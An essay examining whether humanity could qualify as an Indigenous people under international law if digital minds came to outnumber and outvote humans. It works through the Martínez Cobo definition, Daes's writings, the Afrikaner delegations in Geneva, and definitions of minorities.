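The plain meaning of the words favours digital minds. An invader comes from somewhere else, and a mind that first exists in a data centre in Virginia has no earlier home. In Daes's Latin terms, it would be one of the *indigenae*. Colonists also tend to have a mother country that sends them and profits from them. Digital minds as a group would have none, though the companies that owned them might play a similar role.

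Humans would also bear some responsibility for the newcomers' presence, because they would have built these minds deliberately, largely out of human writings, and put them to work. It would be strange for humans to then complain that the minds are here. Parents are in a comparable position. Nobody calls the young invaders, even though each new generation eventually outvotes its parents, takes over their offices and changes their customs.

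The comparison with children has limits. Children take nearly two decades to reach voting age and grow up in the households of the people they will replace, whereas digital minds might come to outnumber humans ten to one in six years. Saying that "humans" made the newcomers is also misleading, because a few companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems. A herder in Tanzania who had no say in building them did not invite them.

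Digital minds would not have chosen to come into existence where they did, but this does not settle whether they can count as invaders. Britain transported convicts to Australia against their will, and Aboriginal Australians still lost their land.

On the opposing view, what matters is whether the newcomers later subjugate the people who were there before, not where the newcomers came from. The legal texts give this some support, since "other means" in 1972 and "other forms of subjugation" in 1986 are broad phrases. The ILO's first convention on the subject, No. 107 of 1957, defined Indigenous peoples by descent from a country's inhabitants at the time of conquest or colonisation. Its replacement, Convention 169, went further by adding the establishment of present state boundaries, which a government can draw without any newcomers. If digital minds took over and redrew those boundaries, humans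 might meet this part of Convention 169 without proving an invasion.

Subjugation alone is not enough to make a population Indigenous. A general who seizes power subjugates the population, but nobody concludes that it has become Indigenous. In recognised cases, the dominant group has its own identity and institutions, which have displaced the earlier group's institutions. Digital minds could fit that description better than a military junta does, but they would still have to do something to humans, such as taking their land or their votes. Coming into existence would not count, and neither would winning an election under rules that humans wrote.

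Dating the invasion is a further problem. In the early stage of the three-stage example, digital minds have no legal standing, so any subjugation at that point is by humans. Suppose digital minds seize power by force much later, when there are 80 billion of them. If the seizure is the invasion, the "pre-invasion" society already included tens of billions of digital minds, some of whom may have opposed the seizure. Humans could not claim to be the only successors of that society.

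The 1972 wording suggests a way around this, because it treats arrival and conquest as separate events. The Indigenous group descends from whoever was there when the newcomers arrived, and the conquest can follow later. In New Zealand, European traders and missionaries lived among the Māori for decades before 1840. Similarly, humans would be the earlier inhabitants because they were here when the first digital minds were created, and a later seizure of power by digital minds would count as the subjugation. This is probably the best reading available to humans, but it requires a court to treat "arrived" as if it meant "appeared".

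### The dispute over Asia and Africa

Governments have already argued about how foreign an invader has to be. In late 1995, a working group of the UN Commission on Human Rights met in Geneva to discuss the draft declaration on Indigenous rights. According to Daes, some delegations held that the concept of Indigenous peoples applied only where settlers from overseas, with alien cultures and values, had subjugated and physically dispossessed the original inhabitants and had been the real beneficiaries of independence. These delegations thought such conditions had largely occurred only in the Americas and Oceania, which would have excluded most of Asia and Africa.

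Daes replied that this proposal departed from Martínez Cobo and the ILO in one concrete respect, by requiring the aggressors to come from another region of the world. She saw no justification for treating long-distance and short-distance aggression differently, and thought it logically impossible to draw a line between them. The proposal also assumed that peoples differ more the further apart they live, but the information the Working Group received every year contradicted this.

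Daes's argument that distance is a poor guide to how alien a ruler will be concerned neighbours, who have a homeland of their own. It could be extended to minds with no homeland elsewhere, since a mind built in the next street could be more alien than a settler from the other side of the world. But Daes objected only to the rule about where the aggressors came from, and she still required aggression. On her reasoning, digital minds could not escape the charge of invasion by showing that they were made locally, but their accusers would still have to show what they had done.

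One of Daes's historical examples is more discouraging for humans. After the Boer War, Britain, an overseas empire, brought the Dutch settlers already living in South Africa under its rule, yet nobody supposed that the Berlin promise to protect Africa's "indigenous populations" covered them. Daes attributes this to an unspoken element of race in the word. She is surely right, but the Boers had also governed their own republics and ruled over Africans. As a governing population that lost power to a stronger newcomer, they resemble humanity more than the Māori do. Few people would defend the diplomats' usage today, but it is hard to find anyone since who has called the Boers of 1902 an Indigenous people.

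African activists later widened the concept so that it depended less on who came first. Moringe ole Parkipuny, a Maasai activist and former member of the Tanzanian parliament, addressed the Working Group in August 1989, the first African to do so. History News Network's *Is it Time to Rethink the Term "Indigenous"?*, an extract from a New Yorker article, traces his interest to a visit to the United States. According to the extract, he spent two weeks with the Navajo and two with the Hopi, and was struck by how similar their problems were to his own people's. He told the Working Group that others regarded pastoralists' way of life as outmoded and "a hindrance to progress", and that the state did not respect their rights to their land and identity.

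The Maasai do not claim to have been the first people in Tanzania. Their oral histories describe a migration there several hundred years ago from a place called Kerio, probably near South Sudan. The Sami are Indigenous although their Siberian ancestors reached Scandinavia later than most of the ancestors of modern Scandinavians. By contrast, hardly anyone describes Icelanders as Indigenous, although the Vikings settled Iceland before the Māori settled New Zealand and only a handful of Gaelic monks had reached it earlier.

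Humans today are in the position of the Icelanders. They were there before the newcomers they are worried about, and they run the place.

The working group on Indigenous populations set up by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights sided with Parkipuny in a report that the Commission adopted in 2003. Its members thought it unconstructive to debate who was aboriginal in Africa, apart from a few clear cases such as the San. They instead emphasized a group's definition of itself as distinct, its dependence on its traditional land for survival as a people, and its experience of subjugation or exclusion because its way of life differs from the dominant one. They also noted that white colonists were not the only people who had dominated others, since dominant African groups had suppressed marginal ones within the same state after independence.

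Under this approach, a human claim would depend on how the digital majority treated people, and it would hardly matter whether digital minds arrived or were created. If the majority cleared farmland for data centres because it considered farming a waste of space, the farmers' complaint would closely resemble Parkipuny's. But office workers in the same country might have lost nothing they depended on, and the African criteria give no obvious reason to include them just because they were human.

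### Kingsbury's constructivist account

The overseas-settler dispute also prompted a 1998 article by Benedict Kingsbury in the *American Journal of International Law*. Kingsbury thought it a mistake to seek a single definition to settle every case in advance. In his constructivist account, the meaning of "Indigenous peoples" develops as groups make claims and governments and international bodies accept or reject them. General criteria come out of that practice, and people then adapt them to the next case.

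He still thought that some requirements were essential, and he listed four:

- self-identification as a distinct ethnic group
- historical experience of, or vulnerability to, severe disruption, dislocation or exploitation
- a long connection with the region
- the wish to retain a distinct identity

Kingsbury counted historical continuity with prior occupants, especially by descent, as a strong indicator that a group is indigenous, but did not require it. The other strong indicators were non-dominance and a close cultural tie to a particular area. His list does not mention overseas settlers.

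On the question of invasion, this account is the easiest for humans to satisfy, mainly because of the word "vulnerability". Humans could meet it before digital minds had wronged them. By the middle stage of the example, they could plausibly argue that they were exposed to severe dislocation even though they still held every vote. Their long connection with the region is beyond dispute.

The first requirement is a much worse fit, since humanity is not an ethnic group and contains thousands of them. A constructivist might answer that the concept has widened before to include peoples such as the Maasai, who also looked like a poor fit to people who thought "Indigenous" meant "first". But it widened because pastoralists and hunter-gatherers came to Geneva with grievances that the Navajo and others recognised as their own. Nobody has yet made such a claim for humanity, so Kingsbury's approach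 has no practice to draw on for an answer.

### Harari's comparison with immigrants

At Davos, Harari compared AIs to immigrants, which is gentler than calling them invaders. In Digital Watch's transcript of the session, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he predicts an immigration crisis in every country, with newcomers that travel at the speed of light and need no visas. Some people worry that human immigrants take jobs, change the local culture and may be politically disloyal. Harari was not sure this was true of all human immigrants but thought it would definitely be true of AIs, which would probably be loyal to a company or government in China or the United States.

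He was not talking about digital minds in the sense used here. In the same speech he called it obvious that AIs are not persons, because they have neither a body nor a mind, and he saw no evidence that they feel anything. He wanted leaders to decide whether the law should treat them as persons anyway, as it does companies and, in New Zealand, rivers.

The comparison works best for a single country. The 1972 definition concerned the inhabitants of "the present territory of a country", and a mind trained in Oregon by a Californian company and put to work in a Kenyan hospital would have come to Kenya from another part of the world in a fairly ordinary sense. Kenyans could then satisfy this wording, though Oregonians and humanity as a whole could not. The difference between Kenyans and Oregonians seems arbitrary, and Daes's objection to cut-off distances applies here too. In the three-stage example,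 the electorate is the whole world, so no one could come from abroad.

Immigrants also differ from invaders in that they join a society and live under its laws, whereas settlers bring their own or make new ones. In the early and middle stages, digital minds live under laws that only humans vote on, so it is reasonable to call them immigrants but not invaders.

At Davos, Harari told another story about how an invitation can turn into a conquest. Vortigern, king of the Britons, was losing to the Picts and the Scots, so he hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries. They won his war, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it over. Harari called the story part myth and part history. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks an invitation rules out a later conquest. It does not quite answer the argument about creation, because Vortigern did not make the Anglo-Saxons, who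 came from across the sea.

He has also used the opposite image, of AIs as natives, though of bureaucracies rather than countries. According to the description of his 2026 Tanner Lecture at Oxford, reproduced in Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, AIs are "native bureaucrats", able to remember all the laws, transactions and scriptures far better than any human.

### Emulations and common ancestry

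Emulations are hard to classify as either indigenous or invaders. An emulation of a woman born in Tromsø in 1990 would have no body and would not have children in the usual way. But it would remember her childhood, speak her language and perhaps keep her religion. It would also remember the world before there were any digital minds, which a biological human born in 2100 could only read about.

Whether a brain emulation shares "common ancestry" with the original occupants depends on what ancestry means. If it means genetic descent, the emulation has none of its own, though the person whose brain was copied did. If it means that one's mind and character come from earlier members of the group, the emulation has a better claim than a digital mind trained on the writings of strangers. This question would have to be settled under the 1972 definition, which covered only "existing descendants" of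 the earlier inhabitants, but not under the final one, which allows culture or language to establish continuity without ancestry.

Humans who wanted to exclude emulations could insist on biological descent. Daes recalls that some countries used to decide who was Indigenous by parentage or proportion of blood, and that this came to be seen as discriminatory because it took the decision away from the peoples themselves. A human community that freely adopted such a rule would not repeat that particular wrong, but it would still class emulations who remembered growing up there with the invaders.

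Accepting emulations as members also has a drawback. A digital majority made up largely of copies of a few thousand people would descend, in this looser sense, from the population it had displaced. Suppose 20 billion of the 80 billion digital minds in the late stage were emulations and humans accepted them all. The group's share of the world's voters would rise from 9 per cent to 32 per cent, but biological humans would be only 29 per cent of the group, and the emulations could outvote them on who else belonged.

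## Distinctness, self-identification and recognition by others

The Martínez Cobo definition lets a group decide for itself whether it is distinct and who its members are. Humans could therefore meet the condition of distinctness whenever they chose, but so could almost any other group. In the 1990s, some unlikely groups presented themselves at the UN as Indigenous.

### The group as its own judge

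Martínez Cobo gives his reasons in paragraphs 368 to 375, just before the definition. He says that Indigenous peoples have the right to define what and who is Indigenous, and that no state may use laws or regulations to interfere with their choice of members. Following social scientists, he says that an ethnic group exists through the differences its members perceive between themselves and the groups they have to interact with, and lasts only as long as they perceive them. The group decides whom to adopt, whom to ostracise and who may represent it, and it can change its rules on these matters at any time.

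He sets one limit, in paragraph 372, by rejecting "artificial, arbitrary or manipulatory definitions", but he doesn't say who decides whether a definition is manipulative. His argument is also circular, because only Indigenous peoples may decide who is Indigenous, and one must already know who they are to ask them. This matters little for the Sami or the Maliseet, whom hardly anyone would leave out, but it is a serious problem for a claimant that nobody has yet recognised.

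Humanity would have to see itself as different from digital minds, want to stay different, decide who belongs to it and choose representatives. Humans undoubtedly see themselves as different from machines, but people do not become an ethnic group by distinguishing themselves from their tools. Once humans treated digital minds as another group in the same society, as the definition presupposes, they would find it hard to justify denying those minds legal standing.

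Humans have never drawn this kind of boundary around their whole species, because every group of persons they have met in recorded history was also human. People have often contrasted themselves with animals, but animals do not hold property, vote or sit on juries, so nobody has needed a legal identity as a human to deal with them.

A shared identity can develop fairly quickly, though. In her 1995 note, Daes wrote that people in some countries who had once been ashamed or afraid to call themselves Indigenous were now proud to do so. She thought that many hundreds of peoples, from all regions, had come to share "a sense of common vision and experience". If peoples as far apart as the Navajo and the Maasai could come to share this sense, so could Danes and Kenyans once digital minds outnumbered both.

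Humanity may find it harder to meet the requirement of wanting to stay distinct, because humans are unlikely to agree about it. If copying a brain became cheap and safe, some people would choose to live as emulations, and others would regard that as a form of suicide. If 6 billion of the 8 billion humans preferred to become emulations, the 2 billion who wished to stay biological might still be determined to pass on their identity, as the definition requires, but the claim to indigenous status would then belong to them and not to humanity as it exists today.

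### Whether humanity could be one people

Nothing in the two 1966 covenants suggests that humanity as a whole is one of the peoples entitled to self-determination. The closest thing in existing law is probably the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. It vests the minerals of the deep seabed in "mankind as a whole" and has an International Seabed Authority, whose members are states and the European Union, act on mankind's behalf. A treaty can therefore make humanity an owner and appoint a body to act for it, but owning minerals is a much narrower right than self-government.

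Humanity could claim self-determination against digital minds, of which there would be 80 billion by the late stage. This would answer the objection that self-determination has always been a claim by some humans against others, so that humanity as a whole has nobody to claim it against. The more serious difficulty is what would happen to existing peoples.

In the 1990s, governments and Indigenous representatives argued over whether to write "people" or "peoples". The United Nations' *Report of the Working Group on Indigenous Populations on its twelfth session* (1994) records both sides. Brazil's observer opposed "peoples" because it would let Indigenous people claim self-determination and make them subjects of international law. A Mr Jackson, reporting the concerns of Indigenous representatives at the previous session, had said that calling them "people" or "populations" would destroy "their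 collective basis" and continue colonial domination.

Treating humanity as a single people would revive that fear. If the right of self-determination belonged to all humans together, a majority of humans would presumably exercise it, and Indigenous peoples make up about one in twenty humans. They could lose control over their own affairs to other humans, after spending decades trying to win it from states.

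It would be better to treat humanity as a category of peoples, as "Indigenous" already is. Martínez Cobo defined "communities, peoples and nations", and the Sami and the Maasai are separate peoples although both are Indigenous. Danes, Maasai and the Wiradjuri of New South Wales could each make their own claim against the digital majority where they lived. They would lose little by claiming separately, since most of the rights in the 2007 Declaration concern particular lands and institutions.

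Some questions would still affect all humans at once, such as the voting rules for the single world electorate in the example. Humans would need their own representative body to speak for them on these questions, because in the late stage today's governments would answer mainly to digital voters.

The Working Group discussed a similar problem in 1994 while considering a permanent UN forum for Indigenous peoples. One proposal would have given ten seats to Indigenous representatives, five to governments and five to independent experts. Another would have given eight to Indigenous representatives and seven to governments. A human assembly could use such a formula to guarantee seats for Indigenous peoples, who would otherwise have about 5 per cent of them. Martínez Cobo's rule that a group chooses its own representatives does not yet help humanity, because humanity has no way of choosing them.

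### Emulations and others who call themselves human

Self-identification alone would not work as a test of membership for minds that could copy themselves by the billion. The requirement that the group accept each member deals with this, but it also lets existing members turn away someone who has lived among them since childhood.

That has happened in human communities. Julia Martinez's children grew up on the Santa Clara Pueblo reservation in New Mexico and spoke its language, Tewa. The pueblo denied them membership because their father was Navajo, but accepted the children of men who had married outsiders. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let federal courts overrule the pueblo. The case is hard for defenders of group autonomy. It suggests that if courts treated humanity the same way, an emulation who was born human and remembered a human childhood might have no remedy if excluded.

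Suppose a Yoruba couple in Lagos raised a digital mind as their daughter, and she thought of herself as both Yoruba and human. If the Yoruba accepted her but a world assembly of humans ruled that she was not human, the assembly would be overriding a people's decision about who belongs to it, which Martínez Cobo said no state may do. A single rule excluding all digital minds from humanity would therefore conflict with the principle humans were using to justify it. Each people would have to decide separately, and their answers would probably differ.

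Digital minds that were turned away everywhere could still form their own group. They would see themselves as different from biological humans and from other digital minds, and could set their own membership rules. If they called themselves human, the definition would not give biological humans a better right to the name.

Humans would also have reasons to change the rule from case to case, since accepting emulations would give the group more votes and excluding them would leave more land for everyone else. A group that counted emulations as human in elections but as outsiders when dividing land would violate paragraph 372. But Martínez Cobo also let groups change their rules without outside interference, so it is unclear who could stop such a group.

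### The contested delegations in Geneva

Daes wrote in 1995 that the Working Group on Indigenous Populations had never refused to let an Indigenous participant speak, and that no Indigenous community or person should be denied the right to express a view peacefully. She also noted that a few Indigenous representatives at the 1994 session had said that certain participants who claimed to be Indigenous were not, but she did not name those participants.

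They probably had in mind the Afrikaner Volksfront and the Rehoboth Baster Community. According to the United Nations report on that session, eighty-two Indigenous participants signed a petition expressing concern about the presence of these two groups. I can't be certain of the match because the recorded reason, "alleged racist backgrounds", differs from the complaint Daes described.

Koch (1995), in *Rightwingers hijack indigenous indaba*, describes the Volksfront as an ultra-right-wing group that wanted a Boer homeland in South Africa. The 1994 session opened on 25 July, three months after the election that ended white rule. The Basters are a harder case. The *World Directory of Minorities and Indigenous Peoples* (2008) describes them as a mixed-race, Afrikaans-speaking community whose ancestors moved from the Cape to Rehoboth, in what is now Namibia, in the nineteenth century. Some of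 those ancestors were Khoi, who had lived at the Cape before any Europeans. In *On the Discrimination of the Rehoboth Basters*, their lawyer, Peeters (1993), had already presented them to the Working Group as an Indigenous people.

In a third dispute at the same session, the objection came from a government. Australia wrote to Daes that the Pitcairn descendants were not the indigenous people of Norfolk Island. Their ancestors, descendants of the *Bounty* mutineers and their Tahitian companions, moved from Pitcairn to Norfolk in 1856.

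The Working Group's conclusions for 1994 do not mention the petition. Its report lists the Volksfront and the Basters separately from most of the Indigenous organisations, but the main list also includes "other organizations and groups", so the separate listing was not really a ruling. Daes asked participants to use the Martínez Cobo definition until the Working Group had a new one. The next year she added that a group's presence did not necessarily mean that members of the Working Group accepted it as Indigenous.

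In May 1995 the two groups appeared to be working together. Koch reported on plans for a conference in South Africa to prepare resolutions for Geneva. The Basters' leader, J. G. A. Diergaardt, was named as convenor, and the secretariat's telephone numbers were those of the Volksfront's offices in Pretoria. Invitations went to San and Griqua groups, the Inkatha Freedom Party and the rebel movement Unita. The International Work Group for Indigenous Affairs, a campaigning organisation, feared an attempt to hijack the UN process. Koch thought the alliance might attract many of the minority groups on the list because they had real grievances.

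The United Nations' *Report of the Working Group on Indigenous Populations on its thirteenth session* (1995) records that the Volksfront returned to Geneva that July, along with the Basters and an Interim Council of the Boer People. Several Indigenous representatives complained that non-Indigenous political groups were abusing the principle of self-identification. They wanted to stop the descendants of former colonists from using the concept. José Bengoa still held that self-identification was inalienable and had to be part of any definition.

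The United Nations' *Report of the Working Group on Indigenous Populations on its fourteenth session* (1996) lists the Rehoboth community among the participants but no Afrikaner or Boer organisation. The anthropologist Adam Kuper writes in *The return of the native* that a delegation of Boers gatecrashed the first meeting of the UN's Indigenous forum in Geneva in 1996 and was thrown out. This is hard to reconcile with the UN's records. Afrikaner groups had attended openly in the two previous years, and in 1996 the Working Group was still discussing whether to create a forum. Kuper may be describing people who were never listed as participants, or the story may have been exaggerated in retelling.

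The Volksfront attended at least twice without winning recognition, though the surviving reports show no formal decision against it. Whatever protection Afrikaners kept came from South Africa's constitutional settlement. Yet they easily met the test of distinctness, because they had their own language and churches and wanted to keep them. Like the Boers in 1902, they had also just lost control of a state. Power had passed to a majority they had long excluded from it.

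Humans would have a better claim than the Volksfront in one important way. Afrikaners descend largely from colonists who settled among people already living in southern Africa, whereas humans would have been on Earth before any digital mind. The complaint about descendants of colonists would therefore not apply to humanity in a dispute with digital minds, but the complaint about racism might have a counterpart. If humans asked for Indigenous status mainly to stop digital minds from voting, digital minds could reasonably regard them much as the 82 signatories regarded the Volksfront.

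Self-identification was enough for a group to take part in the meetings in Geneva, but not enough to make others treat it as Indigenous. One of Daes's four factors also included recognition by other groups or by the state. Recognition matters in practice because, as she pointed out, UN agencies with programmes for Indigenous people have to make sure that the money reaches them. By the late stage, most states would answer to digital voters, so humans might need recognition from the population they were seeking protection against. They could also seek it from existing Indigenous peoples, but many of them would have good reasons to refuse.

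### The objection from existing Indigenous peoples

Colonial powers imposed the concept of indigeneity on the peoples they conquered and used it to justify taking their territory. McMillan and Rigney (2016) argue in *The Place of the First Peoples in the International Sphere* that Indigenous peoples have since remade it, particularly through the 2007 Declaration, into a means of holding states to account. Mark McMillan is Wiradjuri, and Sophie Rigney is a non-Indigenous specialist in international law. They did not discuss AI, but the history they describe supports an objection to humanity's claim, which is that the states that colonised Indigenous peoples would also be using a concept those peoples spent decades making useful.

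Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States cast the only four votes against the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, though all four later endorsed it. If governments spoke for humanity, these four would be claiming indigenous status for their own citizens even though they recently opposed the rights that come with it.

The best-known statement of the general complaint is *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor*, a 2012 essay by Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang. They argue that decolonisation means giving back Indigenous land and life, and that using the word for other good causes, such as reforming schools, lets settlers feel less guilty without returning anything. They criticise, for example, describing every kind of oppression as colonisation, which hides who is still living on whose land. They were not writing about digital minds, but an Australian landowner who complained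 of colonisation by digital minds while farming land taken from the Wiradjuri would fit their description well.

Recent Indigenous writing on AI identifies human colonisers rather than digital ones. King (2026), in *AI is Anti-Indigenous*, an essay for the Sogorea Te' Land Trust in California, calls AI a new colonial force but denies that it is conscious or even intelligent. King argues that AI depends on underpaid human workers overseas, on data taken without meaningful consent, and on water and minerals from other people's land. On this account the colonisers are companies and the societies that support them, so humans are both the colonisers and the colonised.

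Some of King's figures cannot be right. King says that a single large data centre uses more than 500 million gallons of water a day, and that all the data centres in the United States use about 1.8 billion gallons a year. At that rate, the single data centre would use the national yearly total within four days. King's argument about who is harmed does not depend on these figures, though. King also thinks that AI will eventually harm even the most privileged people, with the most vulnerable suffering first. That gives some support to the idea that humans have a common interest, but little to the idea that they are all in the same position.

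Martínez Cobo encountered the claim that everyone is Indigenous in his inquiries about Africa, and it came up again at the 1995 session. The observers for Bangladesh and India said that the term did not apply to their countries because the whole population had lived there for thousands of years. If the UN accepted that all humans were Indigenous, such governments could cite that decision to support their position.

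### Whether borrowing the test takes anything away

A defender of humanity's claim could reply that one group's use of a legal test, unlike its use of land, does not stop another group from using it. If humanity uses the Martínez Cobo definition, the Maliseet can still use it for the same purposes. The category has also grown before, when the Maasai joined it in 1989, without obvious harm to earlier members such as the Navajo.

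This is a good reply to anyone who objects to the comparison itself, because asking whether humans would meet the criteria takes nothing from anyone. The reply is much weaker once rights and resources depend on the answer. In 1995 the UN's Voluntary Fund paid for 52 Indigenous participants to attend the Working Group, which had nine public meetings to hear everyone. Such money and speaking time are limited, and a claimant with 8 billion members and two hundred governments could use up much of both.

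Extending the status to everyone could also weaken the rights that come with it. If every human community had the Declaration's right to consultation and consent, a government with a digital majority would need consent for almost everything it did. Its courts would be under pressure to interpret consent as little more than notice and a comment period, and the same interpretation would then apply to the Maliseet.

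McMillan and Rigney cite the legal scholar Kirsty Gover, who thinks Indigenous rights are especially vulnerable because they appear to come from particular histories or political bargains rather than from universal human rights. A status shared by all humans could not rest on any of those histories.

Land is the hardest case for the reply. Suppose a court protected all human landholdings in New South Wales from digital minds on the ground that humans were Indigenous there. If that protection applied only against digital minds, the Wiradjuri could still claim land from a farmer whose title went back to their dispossession. But if the court treated the farmer's title as Indigenous title, both sides would be Indigenous claimants, and how the farmer's family got the land might no longer count for much. Borrowing the test would then have weakened the Wiradjuri's claim.

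The comparison with the Maasai does not remove this worry. The Maasai had never taken Navajo land, and they came to Geneva with similar complaints about losing their own. Most of humanity cannot make the same claims to the peoples already recognized as indigenous.

Humans could avoid much of the damage by seeking a separate status under another name, with a rule that existing Indigenous claims take priority in any conflict. They would lose the Declaration's existing authority and would have to persuade digital minds to accept something new. But they might not be able to claim Indigenous status instead. Martínez Cobo gave Indigenous peoples the right to say what is not Indigenous as well as what is. He probably meant that each people should decide for itself, but the 82 signatories in Geneva were already judging claims made by others. If humans relied on self-definition against digital minds,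 they could hardly dismiss the views of the Wiradjuri or the Sami on humanity's claim.

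## Non-dominance: power and numbers

The Irish come close to meeting the Martínez Cobo definition. Most of them descend from a society that existed before the English conquered the island, they consider themselves a distinct people, and they have worked hard to keep their territory and language. Yet hardly anyone at the UN would call them Indigenous, and an obvious reason is that they have governed most of Ireland since 1922. Under paragraph 379, Indigenous peoples must "form at present non-dominant sectors of society". Humanity fails this condition today, whatever one thinks about invasion or self-identification, because humans run every state.

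### What the condition tests

A group is non-dominant if it lacks control over the state and the main institutions of its society. Martínez Cobo first used the term in 1972 for the result of a conquest, in which newcomers reduced the inhabitants to a "non-dominant or colonial condition". In the final version he left out how the group became non-dominant and considered only its present position. His subject was discrimination, and a group that controls the state has little need for the UN to protect it from the state. Daes likewise thought the condition implied some form of discrimination or marginalisation, which justified international action.

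In her 1995 note, Daes listed the evidence of non-dominance that the Working Group had heard over the years. Indigenous people generally had lower incomes than the average citizen, more unemployment, worse health and less access to education. In some countries they had few or no representatives in political institutions. Many had no recognised title to their land, so governments could remove them from it.

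Several of these signs would be misleading for humans. If competition drove wages down to what a digital mind needs to survive, the average citizen in the late stage of the three-stage example would be a digital mind with a tiny income. A human with a house and a few shares would be richer, and might be in excellent health, but could still be unable to stop a digital parliament from taking the house. Political representation and secure title to land are better tests because they concern what a group can prevent others from doing to it.

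It is also unclear how strict the condition is. In 1996 Daes argued that Martínez Cobo had not proposed non-dominance as a necessary or sufficient condition. She added that a group would still be Indigenous if measures to realise its rights ended its non-dominance. José Bengoa, her colleague on the Working Group, accepted that the peoples who came to Geneva were non-dominant as a matter of fact, but held that this was not necessarily part of what made them Indigenous.

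Both readings are broader than the text, which does not include "usually" or "often". They also make it harder to explain why the Irish do not qualify as Indigenous. Ireland was under British rule until 1922, and independence was arguably a measure that realised Irish rights, so on Daes's reading the Irish should have kept any status they had before. The same applies to the majority populations of many former colonies. Treating non-dominance as optional therefore risks making almost everyone Indigenous, as in the replies Martínez Cobo received about Africa.

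### Definitions of a minority

UN experts have had a similar disagreement about minorities, and several of them wrote competing definitions. An early UN paper described minorities as more or less distinct groups "dominated by other groups". In 1951 the Sub-Commission proposed a definition that covered only non-dominant groups that were loyal to the state and numerous enough to keep up their traditions. Some members of the Commission on Human Rights thought this too restrictive, and the Commission did not adopt it.

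A report by the Minority Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, defined a minority as any racial, tribal, linguistic, religious, caste or nationality group "not in control of the political machinery" of its state. The definition did not mention size, so Black South Africans under apartheid counted as a minority although they made up most of the population.

Francesco Capotorti, who studied minority rights for the UN in the 1970s, defined a minority as a group that was both smaller than the rest of a state's population and "in a non-dominant position". Its members had to be nationals of the state, differ from the rest in ethnicity, religion or language, and show some wish to preserve the difference. Daes points out that such a group lacks power and is too small ever to win it democratically. The Canadian judge Jules Deschênes tried to improve on the definition in 1985, but his version was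 essentially the same, with more weight on whether the group wanted to stay distinct.

Asbjørn Eide dropped the power requirement in his 1993 study for the Sub-Commission, which made size and distinctiveness sufficient. But his recommendations, in a separate document published by the United Nations (1993), brought power back by giving priority in protection to members of groups that were "truly vulnerable". A powerful minority would therefore still be a minority, but its members would have lower priority for protection.

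Fernand de Varennes (2020), in *Education, language and the human rights of minorities*, repeated a definition he had given the General Assembly in 2019 as the UN's Special Rapporteur on minority issues. He defined a minority as any group that makes up less than half the population of a state's entire territory and shares a culture, religion or language. A group can qualify without citizenship or official recognition, and even if it is powerful. De Varennes wanted a simple test because governments had used complicated ones to exclude people, in some cases for not being sufficiently "dominated". He also urged UN bodies to stop using definitions that the Commission on Human Rights had rejected, including Capotorti's.

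In another report, published by the United Nations, de Varennes describes states that claimed to have no minorities because their constitutions guaranteed equality to all citizens. A digital government in the late stage could likewise claim that humans are not a minority because they have the same vote as everyone else. Defining a minority by its numbers would rule out that argument.

But a simple count gives odd results in a world with a single electorate. No language or religion is shared by half of humanity, so Mandarin speakers and Christians would each be a minority in the early stage, before digital minds had any power. In the middle stage humans would be exactly half the population, so they would not be a minority even if they all shared a culture. Adding one more digital mind would make them a minority, even if nobody's life changed.

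This oddity is harmless for minority rights. Article 27 protects people's culture, religion and language, and there is little reason to deny a group that protection because it is powerful. Indigenous rights also cover land, self-government and consultation on new laws, and giving those to a group that already controls the state could entrench its control. So it makes sense to drop non-dominance from the definition of a minority but keep it for Indigenous peoples.

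### Four combinations of power and numbers

Power and numbers can come apart in either direction, as these cases show.

| | Dominant | Non-dominant |
|---|---|---|
| **More than half the population** | English speakers in Canada | Indigenous Bolivians before 2006 |
| **Less than half the population** | White South Africans under apartheid | The Sami in Norway |

In 1970 about 17 per cent of South Africa's 21.5 million people were white. They controlled parliament, the army and most of the land, and kept control by denying the vote to nearly everyone else. Capotorti's definition of a minority excludes them because they were dominant. De Varennes's would include their language communities, so Article 27 would have protected the use of Afrikaans, though not apartheid.

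Indigenous Bolivians were in the opposite position. Until the revolution of 1952, a literacy requirement kept most of them from voting. In the 2001 census, 62 per cent of Bolivians aged 15 and over identified with an Indigenous people, but the country's political and business leaders still came mostly from the rest of the population. Non-dominance therefore cannot just mean being a minority, because some of the people Martínez Cobo had most clearly in mind would then fail to meet his definition.

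Numbers based on self-identification can also change suddenly. In Bolivia's 2012 census, which worded the question differently, the Indigenous share fell to about 41 per cent. A census that asked emulations whether they were human would have the same problem on a larger scale.

Dominance is also a matter of degree, which a two-column table cannot show. French speakers in Canada could have gone in the bottom right-hand cell, since the UN's Human Rights Committee has described their position as vulnerable. But Pierre Trudeau, a bilingual Quebecer, was prime minister for most of the period from 1968 to 1984, and French speakers controlled the government of Quebec throughout it.

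### Ballantyne v Canada

The French speakers' position depends partly on whether one looks at Quebec or at Canada. That question was central to *Ballantyne v Canada* (UN Human Rights Committee, *Views of the Human Rights Committee under article 5, paragraph 4*, 1993). John Ballantyne, Elizabeth Davidson and Gordon McIntyre were English speakers with businesses in Quebec, which allowed outdoor commercial signs only in French. In July 1988 McIntyre received official notice that his sign, "Kelly Funeral Home", broke the law. All three complained to the committee, arguing in part that Quebec had violated their rights as a linguistic minority under Article 27.

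English speakers made up about 5,600 of the 15,600 inhabitants of McIntyre's town. They were also a minority in Quebec, but a majority in Canada. Quebec's government argued that French needed protection because English speakers were dominant in North America as well. McIntyre's lawyer replied that within Quebec, French was gaining ground and the English-speaking community was declining. These descriptions could both be true, because they concerned different territories.

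The committee decided that Article 27 refers to minorities within a state, not within a province. A group that is a majority in its province can therefore still count as a minority, but English-speaking Canadians could not, even in Quebec. The three complainants still won on freedom of expression grounds. The committee thought Quebec could have protected French by requiring signs in both languages.

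Four members of the committee, in an opinion written by Elizabeth Evatt, objected to deciding who was a minority solely by national numbers. They warned that a state might then owe nothing under Article 27 to a group that was outnumbered in an autonomous province but not clearly outnumbered nationally. Their concern is reasonable, because a province can have a great deal of power over the people in it. French speakers were dominant in Quebec in December 1988, whatever their position in Canada as a whole. Canada's Supreme Court struck down parts of Quebec's language law on 15 December, and a week later the provincial legislature passed a new version with a clause that let it operate despite the constitutional guarantees of free expression and equality.

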